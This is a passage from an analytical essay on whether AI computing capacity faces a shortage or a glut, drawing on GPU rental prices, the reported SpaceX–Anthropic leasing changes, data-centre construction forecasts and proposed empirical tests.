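Rental prices are more direct evidence of whether there are too many chips, because customers are bidding for the machines themselves. But the price of the same chip depends on the rental terms. On-demand customers rent by the hour and can leave at any time, while contract customers commit for months or years at a negotiated price that the two sides rarely publish. SemiAnalysis found that contracts make up most of the market by value, so it surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. Its estimate of the typical price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose almost 40 per cent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

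Someone watching other prices would have missed this. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that combines prices from clouds, marketplaces and its own survey, giving the large clouds more weight. The page also shows how the different H100 prices moved:

| Month | Composite index | On demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
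| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | sold out | $2.00–2.70 |

The composite index fell slightly during the worst shortage in years, and on-demand prices didn't change until there were no chips left to rent. Providers keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods, while the share of chips rented rises and falls, so SemiAnalysis considers that share the better sign of demand in the on-demand market.

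Rents can also rise because supply falls short. In January 2026 the price of memory chips rose sharply, and server makers raised their prices by even more. Some operators delayed or abandoned new sites because the returns now looked too low, which made the shortage worse. Meanwhile, laboratories were renewing their contracts for old H100s, so those chips never came back onto the market. SemiAnalysis attributes most of the 40 per cent rise to demand from agents and from image and video generation, but part of it came from these limits on supply.

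SemiAnalysis has an interest here because it helps laboratories find chips to rent and sells its price data. On 1 December, S&P Global's Platts division, which publishes benchmark prices for oil and gas, began daily assessments of chip rents in the United States. They cover the H100, H200, B200 and B300, each with separate prices for on-demand service and for service that the provider may interrupt (吳, 2026, *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*). Platts gives every price per hour and per million output tokens. If buyers and sellers adopt these assessments, people will have less reason to argue about which price to quote.

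### Rents in the autumn of 2026

Rental prices rose most steeply for the newer Blackwell chips. Tunguz reported that Ornn, which compiles indices from completed rentals, recorded $2.31 an hour for a B200 in early March and $4.95 in late April. The price reached about $6.10 by late August and peaked on 8 November at about $9.90, roughly four times the early March price. The August and November figures are calculated from percentage changes in Ornn's index.

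Rental prices then fell. The fullest public account is *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a repost of a report by the news agency Cailian Press. By 23 November, Ornn's price for the B200 had dropped 9 per cent from its peak, to $9.07. The H200 had dropped 16 per cent since 11 November, to $6.53, and the B300 24 per cent since mid-October, to $10.87. The B200 had partly recovered by 28 November, when EconoTimes put it at $9.52, up 4.7 per cent in a week, but the B300 was still falling.

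In the same week, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, now one of the largest providers of rented AI chips, had cut the rent for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. It also said that Anthropic was not renewing its lease on a cluster of about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX was already offering to other customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

SemiAnalysis sent the note only to institutional clients, so the public evidence is limited to press reports about it. The press reports agree on the prices but not on how firm Anthropic's decision was. SpaceX资讯 reports that Anthropic had decided not to renew. 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) says the company reportedly intends not to renew, and IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026) says only that it may not.

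Anthropic's executives told analysts in November that the company's agreement with SpaceX would not run beyond the middle of 2027, according to IT之家. Elon Musk disputed this. He first replied that SpaceX would be happy to have the chips back. A few days later he said Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting and wanted far more capacity. He has an obvious reason to say so, since Anthropic supplied almost a third of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

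Anthropic was still committing more money to other rented chips. Its payments to SpaceX were due to reach $3.1 billion a month from December, up from $1.25 billion in the terms SpaceX had disclosed earlier. The 50,000 H200s are about 4 per cent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimated Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, so the company could give them up as newer chips arrived even if it needed just as much computation.

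### A vanishing premium or the start of a glut

On the milder reading, SpaceX only stopped charging small customers extra. During the shortage they had paid more than Anthropic and Google for the same chips because they had no alternative, and the cut brought their rent down to the bulk price. This fits Musk's statement on 28 November that clusters of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some larger, tightly connected ones were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026). Nebius, another provider, had raised its on-demand price for the B300 by 20 per cent a month earlier.

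Companies renting out chips were also still making a great deal of money. 资本记事 cites a calculation that a fully rented gigawatt of Blackwell chips brings in about $50 billion a year at $10–12 an hour, against costs of about $8 billion, presumably also per year, since Schmidt puts the price of building a gigawatt at $50 billion. SemiAnalysis did not think the market had peaked. It assumed about $12 an hour for a GB300 in its forecasts and expected SpaceX to keep expanding in 2027.

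Others saw the beginning of a glut. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply" in recent weeks. Only weeks earlier, SemiAnalysis had reported that rents were rising. A senior trader at Goldman Sachs named oversupply as the biggest medium-term risk, ahead of power and permits. Much of SpaceX's capacity is on short contracts, and it will install many new-generation chips in 2027, so it has good reason to find customers for its existing chips before rents fall further.

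The $5 offer for the H200s was 23 per cent below Ornn's price for immediate rental, but a discount of that size could arise without a glut. Some commentators took it as a sign that SpaceX itself expected lower rents, and it may well have. If rents for old chips fell 2.5-fold a year, as in the earlier H100 example, they would drop about 20 per cent in three months. A customer who takes thousands of chips at once would also expect a lower price than one who rents a few.

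Policy may also have affected rents. Michael Parekh (2026), in *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, points to American restrictions on Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips remotely in South-East Asia. If those companies lose access, the chips become available to others, and rents could fall even though demand for AI hasn't changed.

The November figures are good evidence that the shortage eased but much weaker evidence of a glut, because a B300 still rented for more than four times its full cost. Jeff Clarke, Dell's chief operating officer, expects demand to exceed supply by more in 2027 than in 2026, and Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, insists that demand is growing faster than the industry can build. Their assurances are weak evidence for or against a glut, because Dell sells AI servers and CoreWeave rents them out.

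### Dearer chips and cheaper tokens

Between late August and late November, Ornn's price for renting a B200 rose by 48 per cent, even after the November dip. Over the same months, Ornn's price for Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. Phillips (2026) argues in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI now costs more to provide than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is widening.

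The two prices have different units, so comparing them requires the number of tokens a chip handles in an hour. In August, a company that rented a B200 at about $6.10 an hour and sold tokens at $1.46 per million had to sell about 1,200 a second to cover the rent. In November it had to sell about 3,400. Epoch AI estimates that a Blackwell chip running Kimi K2.6 can handle between about 19,000 and 52,000 tokens a second, including input, depending on request length. Anthropic's models would have to use at least five or six times as much hardware per token as Kimi before the rent exceeded the revenue from a fully used chip. They may, and chips are not always fully used, but the two price trends alone don't show that Anthropic sells at a loss.

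The number of tokens sold per chip rises when agents reread more cached input, which also lowers the average price of a token. Better serving software also raises the number of tokens sold per chip, which makes an hour on the chip worth more to the renter. The same software improvement can therefore raise rents and lower token prices.

Competition also accounts for some of the fall. Phillips cites a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and 资本记事 reports that, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, price cuts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million. Open models add to the pressure on prices. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (2026), from Ornn, found that completing a task with the cheapest open model of a given quality costs about a fifth as much as with a comparable closed model. A company that runs such an open model on rented chips pays $0.12 to $0.35 per million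 output tokens if it keeps the chips fully busy. A 48 per cent rise in rents would increase that to between $0.18 and $0.52, still far below the usual price of output from closed models.

Large laboratories like Anthropic also rent mainly on long contracts, so Ornn's current price doesn't apply to most of their chips. A small business that needs chips this week pays the full 48 per cent increase. The squeeze that Phillips describes therefore affects companies that rent at current prices and compete with Anthropic to sell tokens, but it affects Anthropic much less.

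### Unrented, unused and inefficient chips

People call a chip idle when no customer has rented it, when a customer has rented it but gives it no work, or when it is working but most of its arithmetic units are waiting for data. Each condition needs different evidence, and only the first shows up directly in the accounts of the company renting out the chip.

Unrented chips were very rare in early 2026, when half of the providers that SemiAnalysis asked could not supply even 64 H100s or H200s. By late November The Information was reporting unsold servers, but there is no public data on the share of chips that are unrented.

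A company may not want a data centre for technical reasons, even when others would use it. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other sites. SpaceX couldn't use the site well for its own models, and Anthropic rented all of it.

Chips that customers rent but don't use are harder to detect, since the owner still receives the rent. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, citing brokers, reports that some AI start-ups appear to have committed to more servers than they need and are quietly looking for others to take them. Subletting alone doesn't prove a surplus, since SemiAnalysis also saw customers divide up and sublet their clusters in early 2026, when they could profit from the shortage. The sublet price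 would distinguish the two situations, because a start-up exploiting a shortage would charge more than it pays, while one cutting its losses would accept less. The brokers' accounts suggest that some start-ups misjudged their needs, but a few firms can do so even during an overall shortage.

One claim is that 95 per cent of companies' own GPU capacity sits idle. This is quite possible, and it need not indicate a glut. A company that buys a server for an internal assistant and keeps it busy two hours each working day uses it for 10 of the week's 168 hours, leaving it idle about 94 per cent of the time. The server may be a poor purchase, but OpenAI couldn't train a model on the spare capacity of a thousand such servers in separate offices.

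A chip's arithmetic units can be idle most of the time even when the chip always has work. In Epoch AI's idealised example of a GB200 rack, serving 29 users at once takes about 44 milliseconds of arithmetic for every 1,000 tokens per user, while reading from memory takes about 880 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are busy only 5 per cent of the time, although every chip is rented and serving customers. The provider may be serving so few users at once to give them faster replies.

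A high idle rate helps companies sell software for sharing chips between users, and helps cloud providers persuade businesses to rent by the hour instead of buying. Anyone quoting such a rate should therefore say which machines it covers and what counts as idle.

Wasted power doesn't mean that anyone has bought too many chips. Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt connection, uses 10 megawatts for cooling and holds 20 in reserve for peaks that its chips rarely reach. It then has only 70 megawatts for computing, even if all its chips are busy around the clock. If operators reduce this waste, they can run more chips at existing sites, which adds to the supply of computing. Nvidia benefits when customers worry about the waste, because it sells each new generation of chips as a way to get more tokens from the same power.

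### Share prices

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index dropped 5.5 per cent, to about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web. In the month to late November, shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius fell more than 30 per cent and those in Iren, another neocloud, fell 40 per cent, 资本记事 reports.

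The fall in share prices does not by itself show overbuilding, though many people took it that way. Share prices depend on expected profits, and a company can lose money on chips that are always in use. SemiAnalysis noted in the spring that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren were near the bottom of their range for the past 6 to 12 months. At that time, H100 rents had just risen by almost 40 per cent and customers could hardly find any chips to rent.

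Some of the reasons for the fall make a glut less likely. Phillips mentions higher borrowing costs and political resistance to new data centres, which hurt the companies' profits but also slow construction. Share prices also move too quickly to track the need for computing. The Nasdaq 100, for example, rose 2.6 per cent in a shortened session on 27 November.

Financial markets matter more for their effect on future building. Lenders used to lend up to 80 per cent of a chip's price but now lend only up to 50 per cent, according to 资本记事. A neocloud with $1 billion of its own could once buy $5 billion worth of chips, and can now buy $2 billion worth. If many neoclouds face the same limit, fewer chips will reach the market in 2027. But laboratories also depend on investors to pay for research, so a long slump in financial markets could reduce demand for chips as well as supply.

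## Why the forecasts differ and what evidence would decide between them

Forecasters can start from the same numbers and reach opposite conclusions. Morgan Stanley expects the world to need about 56 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in 2027 but get only 51, and to need 86 in 2028 but get only 68. MacCarthy (2026), in *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers*, quotes these figures from the Wall Street Journal and agrees that data centres are scarce now. He still expects the industry to build more than it will need, as happened with railways and internet networks, and he thinks the resulting contraction will be large enough to hurt the whole economy.

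### The forecasts side by side

Some widely quoted forecasts are mainly about construction. In *Datacenters 2027*, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) expect builders to add 50 gigawatts worldwide in 2027, about as much as the world had built by the end of 2024. They count more than 24 gigawatts at 40 campuses where construction is well advanced. The investor Brad Gerstner thinks only about 25 gigawatts will be built in total, an estimate that Ontiveros and colleagues dismiss as a hunch.

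Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects American builders to complete 183 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Together with work on later projects, this would take 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms took.

| Forecast | Horizon | Unit | Growth in demand and efficiency | Conclusion |
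|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, by October 2026 | 2027–28 | Gigawatts: 56 needed and 51 built, then 86 and 68 | Need for new capacity rises 54% in a year; the gigawatts already include a guess about efficiency | A growing shortage |
| Deloitte, late 2025 | 2026–30 | Dollars: $400–450 billion in 2026, about $1 trillion in 2028 | Computation needed rises 4- to 5-fold a year, faster than chips improve | The world will need all the planned data centres |
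| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Near future | Tokens per second | Demand rises about 10-fold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, for a model of fixed size | A shortage is near or already here |
| Ontiveros and colleagues, October 2026 | 2027–28 | Gigawatts: 50 added in 2027 | Forecast of supply, from construction and leases | Chips may become scarcer than sites |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | 2032 | 183 gigawatts and $10.3 trillion, United States only | Forecast of supply, from projects | Owners and lenders carry growing risks |
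| MacCarthy, October 2026 | After the present shortage | Data centres | Building outruns customers' demand | A glut, then a recession |

The shortages Morgan Stanley forecasts are small compared with the uncertainty about efficiency. The 2027 shortage would disappear if companies needed 9 per cent less capacity than the bank expects, and the 2028 shortage would disappear if they needed 21 per cent less. Better models and software may cut the computation needed for an answer of fixed quality by half or more each year. A modest error in estimating how much of that saving customers use to get better answers could double the shortage or turn it into a surplus.

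Deloitte's forecasts of demand and spending are hard to reconcile. Deloitte expects demand for all AI computing to grow four- to fivefold a year, a rate it took from an Epoch AI article about the power that frontier training will need, although its own analysts think growth in training has slowed. Deloitte also expects spending on chips to rise from $250–300 billion in 2026 to a little over $400 billion in 2028, or about 20 per cent a year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023. Together, these rates imply that the computing power companies buy would grow only about 1.8-fold a year. If demand grew four- to fivefold a year, the planned data centres would soon be far too few.

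Deloitte's spending forecast also looks low already. Epoch AI projects that hyperscalers' capital spending will reach $770 billion in 2026 and pass $1 trillion in 2027, a year before Deloitte expected spending on AI data centres to reach that level. Epoch AI's figures include some spending on things other than AI.

### How growth rates compound

Much of the disagreement comes from modest differences in growth rates that compound over two or three years. Suppose demand for computation equals capacity today, and capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, reaching 11.6 times its current size after two years. If demand grows tenfold a year, it will be 100 times as large by then, or 8.7 times capacity. If demand grows threefold a year, it will be 78 per cent of capacity, leaving 22 per cent idle. If demand only doubles each year, it will be 35 per cent of capacity.

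The growth of capacity is also uncertain. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock must eventually slow to the same rate. But Li's index of capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in the latest year. The table gives the ratio of demand to capacity after two years at each of these rates.

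| Yearly growth in demand | Capacity grows 2.5-fold | Capacity grows 3.4-fold | Capacity grows 4.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 16 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| 5-fold | 4.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 2-fold | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Two people who agree that demand will triple each year can still disagree about whether to expect a shortage or a glut, because one measures capacity by chip sales and the other by how much agent work the chips can do.

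The balance between computing supply and demand can also change faster than builders can respond. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year, tenfold annual growth in demand would fill half-empty data centres in about eight months, while twofold growth would leave full ones half empty in about 16 months. Getting from buying land to opening a data centre can take more than four years, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026).

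Nobody will observe a ratio of 8.7, because customers can't use more chips than exist. Instead, prices would rise, builders would order more chips, and providers would ration what they had, as Epoch AI reports Anthropic did when it reduced quotas at peak hours. This makes token counts hard to interpret. If growth in token use dropped from tenfold to fourfold a year, customers might have all the computing they want, or providers might have run out of chips, and prices would help to show which.

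### What the forecasters count

MacCarthy uses both meanings of overbuilding in one paragraph. He writes that the industry will build more data centres than future computing demand requires, which would leave machines idle. He then describes a bubble in which customers' demand can't support the investment, which would cause losses. Gartner's estimate of spending exposed to impairment is about losses, as are most of Van Nieuwerburgh's warnings about debt and obsolete equipment, so neither contradicts Schmidt.

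Forecasters can also easily count efficiency gains twice. Suppose Morgan Stanley's demand forecast of 86 gigawatts for 2028 already assumes that a gigawatt will do 1.3 times as much work as the year before (an invented assumption, though close to Epoch AI's figures for hardware). A sceptic who divides 86 by 1.3 to account for better chips gets 66 gigawatts. That is less than the 68 gigawatts the bank expects builders to deliver, so the sceptic predicts a glut only because the efficiency gain was counted twice.

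Epoch AI has the opposite problem and acknowledges it. Its capacity estimate holds model size fixed, but the customers behind the tenfold growth in tokens may have been moving to smaller models. If computation per token halved each year, demand for computation grew only fivefold a year, and the ratio after two years is 2.2 instead of 8.7. If computation per token fell by two-thirds a year, the ratio is 0.96 and there is no shortage. But efficiency also makes new uses affordable, which may account for some of the tenfold growth.

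Some forecasters treat orders as evidence of use. Ontiveros and colleagues base their forecast partly on just under $1 trillion of binding data centre leases that tenants signed in 2026. These leases are good evidence that the data centres will be built, but much weaker evidence that the tenants will need them, because each tenant signed based on its own forecast. The same gigawatt can also appear as a laboratory's commitment, a landlord's backlog and a chip maker's order, so adding these up counts it three times.

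Anthropic is the largest example. Vaughan reports in *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint* that the company has signed about $530 billion of leases and that every server it can plug in sooner could be very profitable. Parekh puts its capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026, and expects it to reach 9.5 in 2027 and pass 15 in 2028. Its power would then triple from 2026 to 2028. If computing per watt improves 1.3-fold a year, Anthropic's computing would grow about 2.3-fold a year. A company that expected tenfold growth in its need for computation would presumably want more, though it may not be able to get it.

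Forecasters also look at different years. Alderson expects the shortage to get worse through 2026 and 2027 and to ease in 2028, when new chip factories open. Morgan Stanley's gap is for 2027 and 2028, and MacCarthy's glut comes after the shortage, so all three could be right. But a company that installs a chip in 2028 needs it to earn money until about 2033 to recover its cost, and a shortage in 2028 would help for only part of that time.

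Morgan Stanley's longer forecast implies that building will slow. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Forecasts 316 GW of Worldwide Data Center IT Capacity* (2026) reports that the bank expects capacity to grow from 136 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 316 in 2030. If builders add 51 gigawatts in 2027 and 68 in 2028, only 61 remain for 2029 and 2030 combined. Part of this drop may arise because the longer forecast counts only the power for computing equipment, while the yearly figures may include cooling. Subtracting a typical allowance for cooling from the yearly figures would leave about 80 gigawatts for the last two years, which is still a slowdown. The bank could expect demand to weaken by then, or power and money to run short.

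The definition matters even within one bank's forecasts for a single year. TMTPost's *大摩：2027年超大规模及新兴云厂商数据中心新增算力将同比激增48%* reports that Morgan Stanley expects 32 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027 from hyperscalers and neoclouds, compared with 51 gigawatts in the figures MacCarthy quotes.

### Phantom projects and real delays

Developers often ask several utilities for power for a single data centre, and each utility counts the request. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 gigawatts. Knuhtsen and colleagues judge 311 gigawatts of this to be phantom demand. A Texas law, Senate Bill 6, has begun to discourage such requests by making developers show that they control a site, pay at least $100,000 for a study, and agree to reduce their power use when required.

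Phantom projects can mislead forecasters into predicting an enormous glut if they count all the requests as future supply, or a shortage if they count withdrawn requests as lost supply. MacCarthy cites the news site Heatmap's count of $260 billion in projects cancelled in 2026, but he regards some of the cancellations as a healthy shakeout.

Knuhtsen and colleagues make the same objection to reports that half of the American capacity due in 2026 would be late or cancelled, a claim much like the one Schmidt cited. Those reports relied on an estimate that only about 5 of 12 expected gigawatts were under construction. SemiAnalysis found more than 5 gigawatts under construction at two hyperscalers alone. Its forecast of what hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 per cent over six months. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, but it checks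 individual sites against satellite images and local filings, which is better than adding up announcements.

However, well-funded projects do fall behind schedule. Oracle told investors that a campus in New Mexico would be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027. The state refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, federal regulators opened a full review, and SemiAnalysis now expects the site to first receive power in 2029.

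Political limits became more serious during the year. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues dismissed most moratoria because almost nobody was building in the places they covered. In Maine, where the governor vetoed a statewide ban, developers had planned less than 5 megawatts. By late October, MacCarthy reported halts to new construction in Texas and New York and new limits in Pennsylvania and Oregon. Parekh describes the Texas measure more narrowly, as a pause on grid connections and air permits while the state carries out audits through December.

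In November, candidates who had promised to pause or slow data centre construction won the governors' races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Parekh cites an estimate that those states have more than 40 per cent of planned American capacity. One AI investor thought that 25 to 35 per cent of the next year's American construction could be at risk. Epoch AI puts the American share of AI computing since 2022 at 72 per cent. If the United States has the same share of the 51 gigawatts due in 2027, losing the construction at risk would remove 9 to 13 gigawatts. Morgan Stanley's estimated shortfall for that year would then grow from 5 gigawatts to between 14 and 18.

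That estimate is probably too pessimistic. The investor gave it just after the election, and Parekh expects the new governors to be more moderate in office. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expected about 5 gigawatts to open in 2029, a year late. Electricity may be a tighter limit than politics. EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026) reports that American developers could be short of about a third of the power they need.

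A delay prevents a glut only if demand keeps growing in the meantime. If a site opens in 2029 instead of 2028 and growth has stopped by then, the site still isn't needed, and its owner has paid an extra year of interest. Cancellations reduce the risk more reliably but don't eliminate it, because owners who can't open new sites will add capacity by putting faster chips into their existing ones.

### Tests that could settle the dispute

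In the table, the demand case is Schmidt's view that software will use up all the hardware. The idle-capacity case is the view that efficiency gains and construction will add capacity faster than demand grows.

| Test | Demand case predicts | Idle-capacity case predicts | Who holds the data | Can it separate the cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per completed task | Stays level or rises as people set harder tasks | Falls, and the number of tasks grows too slowly to compensate | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Not alone |
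| Spending after price cuts | Grows about as fast as the amount of hardware | Stays level or falls | AI developers; Ramp and OpenRouter for part of the market | Yes, if better models and new customers don't explain the change |
| Rents of older chips when new ones arrive | Fall gradually | Drop quickly towards running costs | Cloud providers, Ornn, SemiAnalysis, Platts | Yes, once many new chips are running |
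| Utilisation at large owners | Stays high as sites open | Falls as sites open | Hyperscalers, SpaceX, neoclouds | Yes, with the right definition |
| Revenue per gigawatt | Stays well above cost | Falls towards cost or below it | Company accounts and contracts | No |

Outsiders cannot see how much computation a completed task takes, only prices, and even those are in dispute. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that token prices at constant quality fell by about half each year, but that the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of answering a question at a fixed level of performance fell 13-fold each year. The estimates probably differ because Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale, while a series that follows the cheapest adequate model falls faster. Zhu's results are also sensitive to the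 choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks that models may have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the yearly price trend by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the size of the main estimate.

Exact figures from a laboratory on computation per task would not be enough without the number of tasks. If computation per task halves and the number of tasks triples, total computation rises by half. If a laboratory's total computation for customers grew more slowly than its capacity while it had spare chips, that would be evidence against the demand case. Rapid growth in both computation per task and the number of tasks would be evidence against the idle-capacity case.

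If sellers pass on their savings in full, level spending on computing keeps only the existing hardware busy, so spending has to grow about as fast as the amount of hardware to keep new hardware busy too. Computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold a year by Li's figures and 3.4-fold by Epoch AI's earlier estimate. If computing per watt improves 1.3-fold a year, the amount of hardware, measured in watts, grows 2- to 2.6-fold a year. Several quarters of level spending while prices fell and capacity was available would be strong evidence against the demand case. If spending instead grew at an annual rate of 2.6-fold or more for several quarters, that would count against the idle-capacity case, at least for the near future.

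Clean tests of how price affects demand are rare, however, because developers seldom cut the price of a model that is already on sale. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that the price of inference of a given quality fell 71 per cent a year between February 2024 and October 2026. The prices of models that stayed on sale fell only 14 per cent a year. Weighted by use, those prices rose by about 11 per cent, because two popular models came off promotional prices. Most of the fall in price therefore came with new models, which people might have wanted even at the old price.

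The same study found that the average price customers paid fell only 17 per cent a year. They spent most of the potential saving on better models, so at constant-quality prices the average token they bought was worth nearly three times as much as one bought a year earlier. This favours the demand case, but a better token doesn't necessarily take more computation to produce.

**Rents of older chips.** An H100 rented for about $2.95 an hour in November 2026. A rent of about $1.20 in November 2027 would match the pace at which newer hardware improved, and would be consistent with both cases. A rent near the running cost of 30 cents an hour by the end of 2027 would count against the demand case. A rent still above $2 after builders had installed Rubin chips in large numbers would count against the idle-capacity case. This test has to wait for the Rubin chips to be installed because construction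 delays would also keep old chips expensive.

*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports one contract renewal that is evidence of lasting demand. CoreWeave renewed a contract for A100s, the generation before the H100, for three years on terms in line with those it usually gets for one-year renewals. But the customer agreed during a shortage, so the renewal is better evidence of customers' fears about supply than of what old chips will be worth in 2029.

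**Utilisation at large owners** would be the most direct test if the owners published the figures. Epoch AI estimates from outside how much capacity five leading developers use for research, training and inference, but some of that capacity can be idle for part of the day. For chips that have power, the most useful figure would be the share of hours that outside customers pay for and use. It should exclude in-house research, which can take up almost any spare chips.

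If that share fell at several hyperscalers for a year while they opened new sites, the demand case would be very hard to defend. If it held steady as 50 gigawatts were added in 2027, people who expect idle capacity by mid-2028 would have little evidence left. A fall at a single company would be much weaker evidence, because that company might only have lost customers to a rival.

Huang said in October 2026 that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion to build, and he put its revenue at $40 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors compared the revenue figure with company disclosures and found that it matches only very short contracts.

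| How long the buyer commits | Revenue per gigawatt per year | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | about $40 billion | CoreWeave |
| 90 days' notice after an initial period | $22–50 billion | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google, estimated by HSBC |
| Three years | more than $20 billion | IREN |
| Five years or more | $9.7–18.7 billion | IREN with Microsoft and Nvidia; Nscale |

Building costs alone come to $8.6–11.4 billion a year over five years. Microsoft's contract, at the bottom of the range, therefore roughly covers them but leaves little or nothing for power, staff and interest. The rows are only loosely comparable because most figures count the power for computing equipment, while Huang's gigawatt includes cooling, and because the companies signed at different dates for different chips.

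Builders could offer the discount for long contracts without expecting a glut. If revenue started at $40 billion and fell 40 per cent a year as the chips aged, it would average $18.4 billion over five years, close to what Nvidia pays IREN. For the average to match Microsoft's $9.7 billion, revenue would have to fall more than 80 per cent a year, too steep for ageing alone. But IREN also gains from having Microsoft as a tenant, because it could borrow at about 7 per cent for that contract, compared with 9 per cent for contracts with customers that have weaker credit.

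Revenue per gigawatt can fall because prices are low or because chips are unrented, so a fall alone can't show whether machines are idle. New five-year contracts priced below the cost of building would confirm investors' fears about losses without contradicting Schmidt. Contracts of the same length priced well above $20 billion would count against forecasts of heavy losses, but tenants could still overestimate their needs and leave chips idle.
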